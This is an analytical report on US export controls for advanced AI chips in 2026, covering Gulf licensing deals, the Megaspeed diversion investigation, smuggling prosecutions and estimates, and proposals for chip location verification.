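The Commerce Department approved the sales on condition that both companies meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It did not specify the requirements, but said that BIS was discussing them with the companies and would monitor compliance.

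Morgan Lewis notes that some Emirati companies have developed compliance systems to meet American demands on physical security, cybersecurity and the prevention of diversion. Physical security keeps people from removing chips or tampering with machines. Cybersecurity protects the data and model weights stored on those machines. Measures against diversion include tracking each chip and checking customers. Customer checks also matter for remote access.

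The Middle East Institute wanted the department to publish the requirements so that chip makers and data center operators could plan their investments. Publication would also have let a Saudi or Kuwaiti company prepare before applying, and let Congress judge whether the safeguards were strict enough. But the details of a particular site's defenses would be useful to a thief, so a published standard would have had to be fairly general.

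### The UAE's promotion in July 2026

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 (chemical and biological concerns) and D:4 (missile technology concerns) to A:5, a group of close partners. The UAE was the first Arab country to join A:5 (Ata 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*). BIS cited military cooperation, Emirati investment, the UAE's export control system and the country's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that year.

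When the US extended enhanced favourable treatment under the Export Administration Regulations to the UAE, it mainly widened the use of licence exceptions for goods other than AI chips, which BIS handled separately (Squire Patton Boggs, *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, 2026). Some press reports wrongly concluded that the UAE could now import AI chips freely.

Moving the UAE to Country Group A:5 would have exempted nearly every buyer in the country from the licence requirement for the most powerful chips, because BIS was then enforcing that requirement mainly by Country Group. BIS therefore announced that it would keep enforcing the requirement for the UAE. Covington notes that the weaker data-center chips had required a licence because the UAE was in Country Group D:4. For those chips, BIS added the country to the regulation by name.

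BIS then exempted approved entities, which it names in a new list:

| Recipient in the UAE | Licence for advanced AI chips after July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not required |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Not required |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud computing subsidiary | Not required until 6 April 2027 |
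| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company focused on AI | Required, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| State-owned companies and government contractors not on the list | Required |
| All other companies, including unlisted American ones | Required |

The exemption applies only if the ultimate consignee and every end user are approved. A distributor in Dubai can handle the order without being approved. But if G42 bought 500 GB300s and installed them in a private bank's building for the bank to run, the bank would be an end user and the supplier would need a licence. If G42 kept the chips and the bank logged in remotely, the supplier would probably not need one, because BIS has traditionally not treated remote customers as recipients of the hardware.

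The risk of smuggling through the UAE helps explain why the bank is not exempt. BIS calls the country a global logistics hub and says it works with Emirati authorities, through an export control officer stationed there, to stop smuggling networks from exploiting the hub. The UAE's huge ports and many trading companies make it a convenient place to redirect a shipment. BIS could trust the Emirati government and a few large firms without trusting every importer in Dubai.

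A company that wants to join the list can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS considers the company's ability to comply with the rules and its past record, along with US security and foreign policy interests. Those interests are broad enough to allow further bargaining. The EAR allow up to 90 days for an ordinary licence, so an approved company would also save time on every later order.

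The listed American companies and the government agencies can also use a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers many sensitive goods. BIS gives the example of thermal imaging cameras for guarding data centers. Amazon can import these cameras under the exception, but G42 and Core42 cannot, because BIS approved them only for advanced AI chips and related items.

### G42's deadline

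The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS says that if the two are not "U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their status. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, according to Just Security.

As Morgan Lewis points out, BIS never defined what it means to become a US company. One possible test is majority American ownership. Another is where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, which is the EAR's usual test for other purposes. G42 could pass the first test but fail the second if it sold 60% of its shares to American funds and kept its management in Abu Dhabi. Even if G42 met the condition, it would want written confirmation from BIS before the deadline, because the list has no exception for a company that does so.

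Because a decision can take up to 30 days, G42 should apply by early March if it wants an answer in time. If the approval lapsed, G42 could keep the chips it had but would need licences for new ones, like any unlisted Emirati company.

If G42 became a truly American company by moving its headquarters to the United States, it would also qualify for the exclusion from the five-country licence requirement. It could then send chips to its own data centers in Malaysia or Indonesia without a licence, which its local competitors cannot do.

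### How the November 2026 rule applies in the Gulf

No Gulf state is among the five countries that BIS singled out as having a higher risk of diversion, but the Secretary of Commerce can add one. The rule still applies in the region in two ways.

First, it put the licence requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 back into the written regulations. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman are all in D:4, so buyers there still need licences. The UAE's position is less clear, because it is no longer in D:4 and the July policy for the most powerful chips relied on the worldwide requirement that BIS has now repealed. However, BIS's summary describes the five-country requirement as an addition to "the current license requirements", which in November included the UAE's. Emirati companies that are not on the list will therefore probably still need a licence.

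Second, the remote access control covers data centers "wherever located". It is in part 744 of the EAR, and when BIS created the UAE list in July, it stated that approval would not override that part. G42 is therefore still subject to the control. It could rent 200 GB300s, which total 12 million TPP, to the Dubai subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer without a licence. It would need a licence to rent the subsidiary one more chip, even though it can import thousands of GB300s for other customers without applying for one.

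For a buyer with no parent in China or another D:5 country, the two licence requirements combine as follows:

| Buyer | Licence to receive the chips | Remote access control |
|---|---|---|
| Approved company in the UAE | Not required | Applies |
| Other company in the UAE | Required | Applies |
| Humain or another Saudi company | Required | Applies |
| American cloud company in Saudi Arabia | Required | Applies |
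| American cloud company in Malaysia | Not required, but supplier reports to BIS | Applies |

American companies are worse off in Riyadh than in Johor, although BIS names Malaysia, and not Saudi Arabia, as a country with a particular risk of diversion. The five-country requirement that applies in Malaysia has an exclusion for American companies, but the older D:4 rules that apply in Saudi Arabia do not. An American cloud company that is not on the UAE list would also be worse off in Abu Dhabi than in Johor.

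The deadline for licensing existing Chinese customers is 17 February 2027, seven weeks before G42's approved status expires, so BIS will have a new reason to look at G42's customers. The UAE also has more to lose than most countries from tolerating evasion, because the penalties BIS threatens include a lower status under the EAR.

Saudi Arabia has sought a similar relationship, and Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to press for similar terms. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE's arrangement to serve as the template. Four days after that arrangement took effect, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule with another general system. Saudi Arabia's best chance of getting chips more easily is therefore probably to negotiate its own deal.

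### What has arrived

Deliveries have been much smaller than announced. By July 2026, G42 had received only what Just Security calls a "first batch" of chips, without giving a number. Humain received at least some chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services were reportedly using them.

Stargate UAE was under construction, and its partners had planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Satellite images suggested in July that work was continuing despite the war, though probably more slowly. At 350 GB300s per megawatt, the first stage alone would need about 70,000 of them, twice the number approved for G42 in November 2025. That approval no longer limits the project, because American partners can supply their own chips and, since July, neither they nor G42 has needed a licence.

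In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced a plan to install around 27,000 chips with up to 84 megawatts of capacity. Hancock reports that installation will happen in phases, beginning in the last quarter of 2026, with larger installations from mid-2027. If the chips are GB300s, their combined TPP is 1.62 billion, which would fit within Humain's approval of 2.1 billion, provided that Humain had not already used more than about a quarter of it. The same number of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips would exceed the approval, with a combined TPP of between 3.8 and 5.4 billion. Each of those chips has a TPP of roughly 140,000 to 200,000, depending on which of Nvidia's published speeds counts.

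The 27,000 chips are less than 5% of the 600,000 Humain had talked about a year earlier. Elon Musk's company xAI also plans a 500-megawatt data center with Humain, which would need about 175,000 GB300s. The US government would have to license those GB300s separately or change the rules for Saudi Arabia.

Licensing may not be the only cause of the slow start. Just Security reports signs of weaker demand in the region for the most advanced chips. It notes that Humain's executives gave few specifics about their plans in a podcast interview in May 2026, and that many new deals apply existing AI to banking or industry, which takes less computing power than training a frontier model. Saudi officials had begun to stress applications even before the war. But a country can also cut its ambitions because chips are hard to get, so the two explanations are difficult to separate.

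Nvidia's change of leadership in November 2026 added some uncertainty to the deals. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that they rest on agreements between governments and should survive the change. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expects Nvidia to honour its contracts but to check end uses more carefully. If US officials also became more reluctant to approve exports, Saudi Arabia would be affected sooner than the UAE, where the approved companies do not have to ask for permission.

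### The war with Iran

In 2026, Iran responded to US and Israeli strikes by attacking Gulf states, and data centers in the UAE and Bahrain were among its first targets. Just Security reports that Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in late July. Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened Stargate UAE in a video. After a ceasefire collapsed in July, Iranian missiles again hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain.

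The war strengthened the UAE's claim to better terms, since the country had supported the American campaign and BIS cited that support when it changed the rules. But the war also made data centers there slower to build and more expensive to insure. Damage to ports and supply chains delayed materials, and the fighting made it harder to attract foreign engineers. By one estimate, only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia.

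Just Security modelled the war's effect on costs. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. For the UAE, the model adds a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5% of the investment each year. Under those assumptions, the expected return in the UAE falls below the return in the United States. The delay alone would make connection four months slower in the UAE than in the United States, and the owner would earn nothing from the building during the delay.

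These assumptions are cautious for a region where missiles have hit data centers. They also concern commercial returns, but Abu Dhabi has strategic reasons to build and can accept a lower profit, while an American cloud company can build elsewhere. The war may therefore leave the Gulf with a larger share of state-backed projects than planners expected in 2025.

### Security objections and replies

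Critics of the agreements worry most about China. According to Just Security, US intelligence agencies had warned about the UAE's relationship with China, and members of Congress repeated those warnings. A company with Chinese partners could pass on chips, rent them out or allow access to the technology stored on them. Supporters answer that the agreements draw the Gulf away from China. An opinion column in the Washington Examiner argues that American chips are displacing Huawei, whose contracts in the region have stalled. If so, refusing to sell could push Gulf buyers back to Chinese suppliers. This is a good argument for selling chips, but a weaker one for selling them without conditions, because G42 and Humain accepted security and reporting requirements in November 2025 and still wanted to buy.

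Just Security's main criticism of the July rule was that it removed those conditions. The US government had attached them to export licences, which approved companies no longer needed. Just Security warned that limits on remote access from China would disappear too. The remote access control has since closed much of that gap.

It does not replace the reporting. In July, BIS did not require special reports on chips going to approved companies in the UAE, whereas a supplier must now report each sale to an American company in Malaysia. Emirati companies may keep the safeguards they built for their earlier licences, and G42 has good reason to do so while it waits for a decision on its status. But BIS would regularly receive less information that could help it notice a problem.

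Another objection is that the deal concentrates computing power in Abu Dhabi. A 5-gigawatt campus could train frontier models or hold the weights of American ones, which thieves might copy. The November rule removed the separate export control on weights. Just Security adds that the United States is giving up control over a scarce resource without any visible new commitments on China or Russia in return.

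The Middle East Institute would reply that the computing power remains part of an American-led system, which would otherwise be smaller. The UAE's promise to match its data centers with equally large ones in the United States supports this argument, as does the plan for American companies to operate the Abu Dhabi sites. But neither is a complete answer. While chips are scarce, each one sent to Abu Dhabi is unavailable elsewhere, and the matching investment increases American capacity only if those data centers would not have been built anyway.

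The US government keeps some influence through future supply. G42's approval expires, BIS can remove companies from the list, and AI chips need replacing within a few years. That influence is strongest before the campus is full of chips, because an operator with 1.75 million working chips could go without new ones for a year or two and train several frontier models in that time.

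## Diversion of chips and enforcement

Chinese companies have obtained computing power from restricted American chips in three ways. Smugglers have brought chips into China, Chinese-controlled companies have bought them in other countries, and data centers abroad have rented them out to Chinese customers. Renting was generally legal until 19 November 2026, though press reports often call all three practices smuggling. The difference between renting and smuggling is central to the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that US authorities have been investigating since 2024.

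### When each practice became illegal

The table assumes that the chips are H100s and that the supplier has no licence.

| Practice | October 2022 to mid-November 2023 | Mid-November 2023 to 18 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending chips into China | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Selling chips to a Chinese-controlled company in Malaysia | Generally legal | Illegal | Illegal |
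| Renting chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers | Generally legal | Generally legal | Illegal above 757 chips, with time until 17 February 2027 for existing customers |

"Generally" allows for older rules on weapons, military intelligence and companies on the Entity List, which applied throughout.

Renting had become a large business before the rule changed. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) reports that in March 2026 TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, was working with a Southeast Asian company, Aolani Cloud, to use 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. At about 40,000 TPP per chip, their combined TPP would be 1.44 billion, which is 120 times the threshold of the remote access control. If ByteDance did not control Aolani and the chips stayed in Malaysia, the plan needed no US licence at the time. Most of the deployment was still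 only planned, since Aolani was then operating about $100 million worth of hardware.

A single chip can move between rows of the table. For example, a Malaysian company might buy it legally, rent it to a developer in Beijing for a year, and then ship it to Shenzhen. To know whether anyone has broken the law, an investigator has to find out where the chip is, who controls its owner, who uses it, and when each of these changed.

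### What Megaspeed is and what it bought

Megaspeed split off from the Chinese gaming company 7Road in 2023 and began renting out AI chips. It became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's accounts for 2024 list seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets.

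Journalists have published three very different totals for its purchases:

- The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a copy of the article, adds that most came from the US branch of a Chinese company.
- Bloomberg News used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records and counted at least $4.6 billion of hardware with 136,000 chips, from Megaspeed's launch to November 2025, as Crypto News Navigator reports.
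- Reuters reviewed internal records that show $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

The customs figure is the best guide to how many chips arrived. The Reuters total is larger partly because it covers different things. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes it as a mixture of contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions from 2024 and 2025, including about $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. The total could include both a customer's deposit and the hardware order it paid for, and some orders may never have been delivered. The customs figure could also double-count chips that went to Malaysia and then to Indonesia, since they could appear in both countries' records.

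If all the chips were H100s, even the customs figure of 136,000 would amount to a combined TPP of 2.15 billion, slightly more than the US government approved for either G42 or Humain in November 2025.

### The connection with Alibaba

Megaspeed's most important known customer is Alibaba, the Chinese online shopping and cloud company. The internal records list $3.6 billion in refundable deposits from Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, and agreements for computing capacity until 2028. According to *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026), they also list an $804 million order for GB300s from a supplier linked to the Chinese server maker Inspur.

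In June 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix pledged IT and network equipment to Apex as security for contractual obligations, according to *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026).

None of this by itself shows a breach of the rules that applied in 2024 and 2025. A cloud company may take deposits from a large customer, and a customer that pays billions in advance will want security. A deposit or pledge does not make Alibaba the parent of Speedmatrix, so the headquarters requirement would not apply on that ground alone. But the payments give investigators a reason to ask whether Megaspeed was buying chips for its own cloud business or on Alibaba's behalf, which could have required a licence.

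The New York Times has also reported that Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, which had co-founded a laboratory with ties to China's armed forces. Alibaba called the report "groundless", according to *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alibaba's link to the laboratory does not show that the laboratory used Megaspeed's chips. If the laboratory did use them, and a supplier knew, the older rules on military use could have applied even to rented computing power.

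### What the authorities suspect

US officials suspect that Megaspeed passed Nvidia chips on to China. The main public evidence is a gap between the hardware it imported and the capacity of the data centers it declared. Running 136,000 chips and their servers would take roughly 180 megawatts for H100s or 250 for GB300s. That is 13–18% of the 1,400 megawatts that industry sources give for all of Malaysia's data centers, so the chips should be hard to overlook if they are running.

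The gap is a good reason to investigate but does not show where the chips went. Some may have been waiting for a building or a power connection, and others may have been in data centers that Megaspeed did not list as its own. Nvidia told Bloomberg it had found no evidence of diversion. It also said Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China, had no Chinese shareholders and offered permitted cloud services.

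The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published a timeline of the Megaspeed investigation on 17 November 2026. Commerce opened the case in 2024 after its monitoring for chip diversion found suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

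The departments published the timeline to correct press reports about the case. According to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), the New York Times had reported that Commerce stopped its investigation in 2025 and passed it to the Justice Department after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted investigators and cited a senior Commerce official's approval. Commerce officials denied that the official had interfered or had told investigators to share information with Nvidia. The joint statement does not settle the dispute, because it gives no date for the handover and describes no investigative step after June 2025.

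Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows all applicable laws. It says that Alice Huang left on 30 August 2025 and that outside lawyers are conducting an internal investigation. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) found no report of criminal charges against the company as of 24 November.

Singapore's police are conducting their own investigation into "suspected breaches of our domestic laws", according to MEXC's *Nvidia client Megaspeed investigated in Singapore for export violations*. Singapore does not generally enforce export controls that another country has adopted alone, so its police need evidence of an offence under Singapore law, such as fraud, even if a sale broke US law.

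### The Nvidia scandal and the Entity List

Singapore and Malaysia both acted in 2025 against the suspected diversion of advanced AI chips. In February, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about the equipment's end users. Singapore's government said the servers had been sent to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. In July, Malaysia began requiring permits for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin.

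BIS announced the November 2026 rule four days after the resignation. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content, since the Commerce Department had drafted licence requirements for Malaysia and Thailand by July 2025. It also highlighted that BIS had never put Megaspeed on the Entity List, although Nvidia had stopped selling to the company 17 months earlier. Unlike a company's own "no sell" list, the Entity List applies to every supplier of goods under the EAR.

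Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay in listing Megaspeed, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Trump defended Lutnick as having been careful not to upset China, which suggests that diplomacy, and not only a lack of evidence, held up the listing. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* that Megaspeed was the first addition to the list since October 2025.

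BIS posted the listing on 23 November, hours after Nvidia's board had reinstated Jensen Huang. It covers seven companies:

| Company | Listed under | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Main company |
| Swiftdata | Singapore | Megaspeed's parent |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions | Singapore | Alibaba subsidiary |
| Speedmatrix | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary |
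| MSFusion | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) | Thailand | Megaspeed subsidiary |

Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. It based the listings on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous", says Apex has never diverted restricted chips, and plans to "seek all legal avenues" to protect its rights.

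Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing of Megaspeed would stop AI chip sales at all. BIS left out a footnote that it has often used to extend such listings to foreign-made goods containing US technology, such as most of Nvidia's chips. BIS replied that its existing rules already cover advanced AI chips made abroad. This reply is consistent with the worldwide foreign direct product rule, which is still in force, but it does not address foreign-made chips too weak to count as advanced. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) identifies these weaker chips as the possible gap.

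The listing restricts new supplies but does not stop Megaspeed from using the chips it already has. Malaysia's instruction to data center operators not to deal with the seven companies could have a greater immediate effect. An operator that follows the instruction would have to remove or disconnect any Speedmatrix servers in its building, including those Speedmatrix bought legally. Mustaffa reports that the trade ministry also warned that it would act against anyone who had broken the law.

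The listing also makes Apex's collateral less useful. If Speedmatrix defaulted, Apex could claim the pledged equipment, but transferring American chips to a company on the Entity List would require a licence that BIS would probably refuse.

### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

Most criminal cases have concerned chips that allegedly went to China. By 17 November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to the Department of Justice. The table lists four of the main American cases and one from Singapore. Prosecutors gave the number of chips in the Florida case. The other chip numbers are rough conversions from dollar values at $34,000 per chip, the average price in Megaspeed's customs records.

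| Case | Goods and value | Approximate number of chips | Legal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: three men | Servers worth about $390 million | 11,500 | Charged with fraud, February 2025 |
| California: two people | Nvidia chips worth tens of millions of dollars | At least several hundred | Charged, August 2025 |
| Texas: Hao Global and its owner | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, including attempted exports | 4,700 | Pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
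| Florida: four people | A100s | 400 | Charged, November 2025 |
| New York: three people linked to the server maker Super Micro | Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly sent to China in spring 2025 | 15,000 | Charged, March 2026 |

The Texas figure comes from a case with guilty pleas, while the other figures were allegations when prosecutors filed the charges. In the New York case, prosecutors said one Southeast Asian company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers through the scheme, but they gave a specific value only for servers diverted over a few weeks. They did not charge Super Micro itself.

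In the Singapore case, prosecutors accused the men of misleading server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. Prosecutors charged them with fraud because the alleged lie was an offence in Singapore regardless of US export rules.

In several of the American cases, goods passed through Malaysia, Thailand or Singapore before allegedly going to China, which gives some support to BIS's choice of countries in November 2026. But the cases also depend on where prosecutors look, and a route through a country with fewer investigators would appear in fewer indictments.

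The Commerce Department also says that its penalties across all export control cases have risen eighteenfold since the Biden administration. This is poor evidence that chip smugglers are more likely to be caught, because one or two large settlements could account for most of the increase and the figure includes goods other than chips.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

The most detailed public estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington. In June 2025, it estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The researchers started from reported cases and made assumptions about how much smuggling had gone unreported. The range is wide mainly because of those assumptions.

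The New York Times, citing experts, wrote in October 2025 that smuggling networks had moved "perhaps hundreds of thousands" of chips. That figure is consistent with the institute's estimate but adds little precision, because the newspaper gave no period or method for it.

The prosecutions support the lower part of the range better than the upper part. The Texas and Florida cases, both begun in late 2024, involve about 5,000 chips over more than one year. The New York case involves a single alleged scheme with about 15,000 chips in a few weeks, and a few undiscovered schemes of that size could bring a year's total above 100,000. Prosecuted cases establish a minimum number of diverted chips only if the allegations are true, and they provide little evidence of the maximum.

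Megaspeed imported 136,000 chips into Southeast Asia over nearly three years, and no authority has published how many of them, if any, went on to China. The import total is close to the median estimate by coincidence.

### What BIS can check

BIS has few people for this work. It had roughly 600 staff in 2025 and a budget of about $191 million, which Congress raised to about $235 million for 2026. The larger sum is less than 2% of the value of the deals in Megaspeed's internal records. BIS also has to control exports of aircraft parts, chemicals, machine tools and many other goods. In 2025, a single export control officer was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australia. The November 2026 rule will give the bureau more licence applications to review and more conduct to investigate.

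Customer screening is the cheapest check, because suppliers do most of it. They look at a buyer's owners, business and past record before they ship. Screening can miss ties like those between Megaspeed and Alibaba. If Nvidia was right that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, a search of its owners would have found nothing wrong. The deposits and pledges that linked it to Alibaba were in private contracts and corporate filings. A supplier also has less reason to search hard when the customer is worth billions. In late November 2026, Nvidia's directory still listed Megaspeed as an official cloud partner, according to Faisal.

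Site visits can establish whether chips are where their owner says they are. An inspector could not count everything at a company of Megaspeed's size. With eight chips to a server, 136,000 chips fill 17,000 servers, and checking one a minute would take 35 eight-hour days. A random sample is much quicker. If a tenth of the servers were missing, the chance that a sample of 50 would include at least one missing server is

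1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%

The calculation assumes that the inspector has a complete list of serial numbers, chooses the sample and can see any server on the list. BIS asked for Nvidia's sales records only in May 2025, at least several months after it had opened the case, so it apparently had no complete list before then. BIS also needs the host government's cooperation, and servers can be moved after a visit. In fiscal 2023, BIS completed about 1,500 such visits worldwide for all types of goods.

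Inspections are even less useful for finding out who rents the chips. A hall of working H100s looks the same whether the customer is in Jakarta or Beijing, so BIS would need contracts and payment and network records from the operator and any reseller.

Company reports can fill some of the gaps. Suppliers that use the exclusion for American companies in the five countries must now report monthly, as Stan notes, and BIS can attach reporting conditions to licences. Over time, this should give officials a list of new chips with their owners and locations, though it will not include most chips that arrived in Southeast Asia before November 2026. The accuracy of the reports also depends on the companies that file them, so BIS still has to check them against other data. Customs records and electricity use are good options, since journalists found the gap at Megaspeed by comparing imports with data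 center capacity.

### Location verification

A chip could also help to prove its own location. In the most widely discussed design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the chip can be no farther away than

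maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply in 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 kilometres, an area that includes Johor and Kuala Lumpur but no part of mainland China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer, because a signal cannot travel faster than the cable allows. The test is therefore good at confirming that a chip is in the right region, as long as nobody can copy the chip's key.

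The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering in late 2026, would require chip makers to build in some form of location verification. Nvidia, the most prominent critic of such requirements, argued in August 2025 that hidden controls in chips would create weaknesses that hackers could exploit and damage trust in American technology. It objected mainly to "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely. Supporters of location verification answer that timing a chip's reply to a server does not require a kill switch, because the reply reveals only the chip's identity and its maximum distance from the server. Any new function can still introduce security flaws, so the design would need independent testing.

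Some evidence supports the concern about trust. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in its H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Buyers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia might also prefer chips that do not report to a server under American influence. A system that reports to the US government only that a chip is still in its approved country would reveal less, though some buyers would reject even that. These buyers have few alternatives of similar quality outside China, which limits the sales Nvidia would lose.

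Manufacturers also warn that location checks would be costly and technically difficult, particularly if Congress sets a short deadline. In December 2025, however, Nvidia said it had developed optional software that lets data center operators monitor their chips, including their location. This weakens the claim that location checks are impractical, but a smuggler would not choose to install the software. A mandatory system would have to work without the owner's cooperation and cover facilities that keep their machines offline for security.

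A missing reply would be the hardest result to interpret, because the chip might be in China or might just be broken, in storage or cut off by a network fault. BIS would then have to send someone to look. Verification would still help BIS choose which of thousands of sites its few inspectors should visit.

Even a perfect location verification system would do little about the other two practices. A chip in Johor would report its correct location whether a Chinese-controlled company had bought it illegally or its Malaysian owner was renting it to a developer in Beijing. On the evidence published so far, location verification might have shown whether Megaspeed's missing chips were in China, but not whether Alibaba was the real buyer of the chips in Malaysia.

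## Whether the controls keep computing power from Chinese developers

The American policy of denying China advanced AI chips depends on four claims:

- Computing power limits how capable a model a developer can build.
- China cannot make enough AI chips of its own.
- Chinese developers make up much of the shortage by renting American chips abroad.
- Closing that route will slow them down.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, stated the aim on the day BIS announced the November 2026 rule. *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) quotes him as saying that America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" and that the rule would help protect the American lead in AI.

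### Whether computing power is the limit

Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-weight model that the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is the best evidence that chips matter less than Moolenaar thinks. The Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经) reports in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* that the model came close to the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic on several tests and partly surpassed them. Yu (2026) notes in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that Moonshot achieved this with comparatively limited computing resources.

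Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of large-scale "distillation" of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one, which takes much less computation than developing the same abilities from scratch. If Kratsios is right, K3 shows that a developer can follow the leaders with relatively little computing power, but it doesn't show that a developer could take the lead with so little.

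Moonshot had also used powerful chips. Kratsios said it had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Buying the servers without a licence would have broken US rules, but renting someone else's chips in Thailand was generally legal at the time. The technology news site The Information later found that Nvidia chips abroad had been decisive in developing K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). K3 is therefore poor evidence that a developer can do without such chips.

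Chinese developers have also become more efficient, needing less computation to reach a given level of ability. Z.AI, another Beijing company, says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, match models with two to three trillion. But American developers can use many of the same methods on more chips, so efficiency alone does not close the gap.

Chinese companies' spending suggests that they see computing power as a serious constraint. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, raised its capital expenditure by 527% in the third quarter of 2026, to 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion), according to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026). In the same quarter, Tencent went from 58.2 billion yuan of net cash to 13.7 billion yuan of net debt, which *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026) attributes to buying computing power.

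The controls limit the training of new models much more than the running of existing ones. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, told analysts that the company could run models on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Tencent's models are fairly small, though, so a company with larger models or more users could need many more chips.

### How many chips China can make

In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip at the time, has a TPP of about 12,500, or four-fifths of an H100's. Huawei's maximum output for 2025 was therefore

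200,000 × 12,500 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 158,000 H100s

That September, Bloomberg News reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of these chips in 2026, equivalent to roughly 470,000 H100s. It may make fewer, because Chinese factories have struggled to produce enough working chips without the most advanced foreign equipment.

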